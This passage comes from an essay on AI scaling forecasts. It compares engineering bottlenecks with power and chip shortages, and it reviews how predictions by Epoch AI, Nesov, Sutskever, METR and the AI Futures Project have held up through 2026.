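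In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman said that coding had changed significantly over the year and that software engineers were becoming more like managers or directors. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains why such changes make AI's effect on developers' speed harder to measure: many developers now run several AI agents at once, so the time they take to finish one task is no longer a good measure of how fast they work.

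AI probably helps scaling most by writing code, reading logs and searching for bugs. It can't make a fault that occurs once in a million GPU-hours show up in a small test, and a flagship run still takes months. If AI removes most of the other work, waiting for large experiments will take up a bigger share of the time each tenfold step takes.

### Limits that engineers can't remove

Shortages of power, money and chips can slow scaling even if the engineering gets easier. A tenfold step can't finish before both the engineering and the computing site are ready. If the engineering for the next two steps takes 16 and 11 months, as in the fast case, but each new site takes 24 months to build, each step will still take 24 months. Better engineers, human or AI, won't shorten the steps unless they also speed up construction.

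Engineering problems and chip shortages look alike from outside a company, but they can be told apart from inside. An engineering problem makes runs restart, go slowly or miss their predicted loss even though chips are available, while in a shortage the runs go well but are smaller than the company wanted.

Shortages can also create engineering work, as they did when OpenAI had to spread GPT-4.5 across several clusters. A company that is short of chips runs fewer experiments and learns more slowly. Conversely, better algorithms reduce the number of chips a given model needs. These links make it hard to say how much of a delay each cause accounts for, but the remedies differ, since a company can't connect a data centre to the grid by hiring more engineers or find out why a run keeps failing just by spending more money.

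### What happened to the forecasts

Epoch AI's 2024 article on scaling to 2030 dealt mostly with supplies, and found electricity and chips to be tighter limits than data or delays between chips. Nothing since has disproved its estimate that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would be feasible by 2030, but developers have used less compute than it considered feasible. A company whose largest run used 10²⁶ operations at the end of 2026 would have to increase its compute about 6.7-fold every year to reach 2 × 10²⁹ by the end of 2030. The largest runs had been growing four- or fivefold a year.

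Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on the forum LessWrong, expected money to become the main limit. In December 2024 he thought that one-gigawatt sites would produce models trained with about 5 × 10²⁷ operations in 2026, and that five-gigawatt sites might follow by 2028. In August 2025 he still expected compute to grow on trend until 2026, with the effects visible in models through 2027, but he thought growth would probably slow later in the decade because he saw too little sign of five-gigawatt sites. He estimated that such a site would cost about $140 billion for the computing equipment and another $60 billion for buildings, cooling and power.

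It's too early to judge that part of the forecast. The earlier part looks too high for Anthropic, since 10²⁶ operations is a fiftieth of the figure Nesov gave for 2026. Anthropic seems to have stayed well below the scale at which Nesov expected money to run short, even allowing for a few larger Claude models and the other uses of its chips.

Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI in 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence, expected ideas to matter more than size. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025, he described 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and said the field was returning to an "age of research", now with much bigger computers. He doubted that a hundredfold increase in scale alone would transform what models can do. He thought that models generalise far worse than people do and that fixing this would take something new. Developments over the following year partly support him,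 since both Kaplan and Brockman have credited research with much of the recent progress. But much of that research improved next-token prediction and RL, which developers were already using.

In early 2026, *METR Time Horizons* also estimated that the time horizon was growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It forecast that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once RL took up a sizable fraction of compute. This slowdown hadn't appeared at Anthropic by October 2026, although METR used a different measure there. If METR is right, Greenblatt's forecast for 2026 was also too low. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year.

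The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has revised its forecasts in both directions. When Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research, 2027 was their single most likely year, though their median dates were later. In a February 2026 review, Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. It defines an automated coder as an AI that a company would keep even if that meant losing all its human software engineers. The date moved mainly because the time horizon was doubling faster than they had thought. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead,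 2026) shortened their timelines only slightly.

The METR study then changed their forecasts sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of 1.7, which put it five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, meaning one that a company would prefer to the best human research team working without AI. Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had previously put the chance of this happening before 2029 at 50%.

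That is a large revision to base mainly on one company, especially when METR couldn't publish most of its strongest evidence. The forecast also assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. Less than three weeks later, Anthropic announced the delay to its next pre-training run.

Pachocki's forecast is newer and more cautious. According to a summary by overfeed.news, fundamental advances in pre-training "could conceivably" come as soon as 2027. A reasonable test would be whether OpenAI's loss falls faster than 0.156 a year without a matching increase in training compute. But the limits Pachocki proposes could interfere with this test because, as Kaplan describes them, developers would commit not to go below a given loss until they could better understand and monitor their models.

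Larsen and colleagues warn that such a limit would leave developers with a growing stock of unused algorithms. If developers later dropped the limit, their models could catch up very quickly, much as OpenAI's may have done in 2026. Larsen and colleagues also think existing base models may already be good enough to produce a superhuman AI researcher with only further post-training. In that case, AI could take over much of the engineering before anyone completes the next tenfold step in pre-training.
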